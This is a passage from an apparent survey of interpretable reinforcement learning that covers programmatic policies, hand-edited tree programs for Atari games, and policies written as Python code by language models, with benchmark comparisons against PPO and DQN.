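This tree had a depth of 30 and no limit on its leaves, so nobody could have read it as a whole anyway. Polenciuc argues that small trees could be just as unpredictable, which is plausible but untested. The target makes such a tree harder to explain at any size, because two robots in the same position at the same moment can act differently if one has earned more reward so far. An engineer would need that history to explain the difference. Leaving the target out may be the simplest fix.

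### Editing a policy by hand

A program can contain formulas, memory and named variables as well as branches. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) were early advocates of searching for policies written as programs. A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that defines what the program may contain. An algorithm then searches for a program that imitates a trained network and, as in DAgger, keeps adding to its examples the situations that the program encounters.

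In a car-racing simulator, the resulting program for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. It adjusts the accelerator according to the gap between the actual and target speeds, how large that gap has been recently and how quickly it is changing. The program-driven car completed its laps but performed worse than the network, although it drove more smoothly, coped better with noisy sensors and did better on new tracks. The sketch had ruled out jerky driving from the start, so some of the credit belongs to the person who wrote it.

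In 2024, Kohler and colleagues changed the behavior of one of their tree programs by editing it. The game Seaquest gives no points for bringing rescued divers to the surface, and neither the network nor the program copied from it reliably did so. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board. This raised the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

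In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two nearly always move together, so the flaw didn't show in normal play, but it mattered in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing one variable name fixed it without retraining. In Tennis, no single program matched the expert, but two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, did better together than one 64-node program.

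The researchers made these edits themselves, knowing the games and what they wanted to change. Another of their examples shows that a program can match a policy exactly and still be hard to read. They copied a human expert's fertilizer schedule for maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program reproduced every action, but it used tests such as whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, which are far harder to understand than the original one-sentence schedule.

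### Programs that language models write

Verma and colleagues needed a person to write the sketch, but a language model can write the whole program. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of 16 Python policies and have GPT-4o-mini write new ones based on the best so far. The model receives each policy's code, its score and images of its behavior, so it can detect, for example, that a car keeps leaving the track at sharp bends. After each round, they keep the 16 best programs.

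Every method got the same number of practice episodes. A score above 1 on the lander task means every landing succeeded, and a score of 100 on the car task means the car completed every track perfectly.

| Method | Lander, training | Lander, new cases | Car, training | Car, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, with images | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Programs, without images | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
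| PPO network | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| DQN network | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |

The programs perform about as well as PPO, even in the car task, where the input is a picture. Both the programs and PPO do worse on new landings, so a policy written in readable code can also overfit. With the newer GPT-5-mini, the search reached a perfect score on the training tracks, even without a starting program.

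Twenty computer-science graduate students who reviewed the programs said they could understand them and particularly praised the comments. That praise calls for some caution, because comments don't affect what a program does. A wrong comment doesn't lower the return, so the search doesn't select against it. In that respect, a comment is a post-hoc explanation inside a policy that is otherwise interpretable by design.

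Later work extends the approach to more games. In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by a language model scored higher than PPO on six Atari games and reached +18 in Pong, where a perfect score is +21. The experiment took 120 calls to the model. However, PPO trained for only 100,000 steps instead of the millions it usually gets on Atari, so the result is better evidence of fast learning than of higher final performance. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes a similar system by Weng, in which a coding agent revises rule-based controllers after studying logs and replays. Its scores are competitive with PPO's.

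The programs can also replace the language model. On 16 single-player text games, *AutoHarness* (2026) compares Python policies with GPT-5.2 choosing each move at a high level of reasoning. The programs did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. They cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640. Two-player games are harder to reduce to a program because a good move depends on what the opponent will do.

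Python can express any policy, including a neural network with all its weights written out, so a policy written as a program is not necessarily readable. Researchers therefore restrict the programs, which can reduce performance. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), on scheduling problems, proves that deeper programs make stronger policies but limits their depth to 4 because people struggle with large ones. Researchers can also restrict the vocabulary. *DiPRL* (2026) notes that if the best strategy needs a loop and the policy language has none, the search may return a readable program that is not optimal.

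Policies can also lose performance because their numbers are poorly chosen. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticizes earlier systems for leaving the language model to guess values such as how hard to brake, and adds a numerical search that tunes them while the model works on the structure. This part of the loss is a training gap, because better numbers can raise the return without making the program longer.
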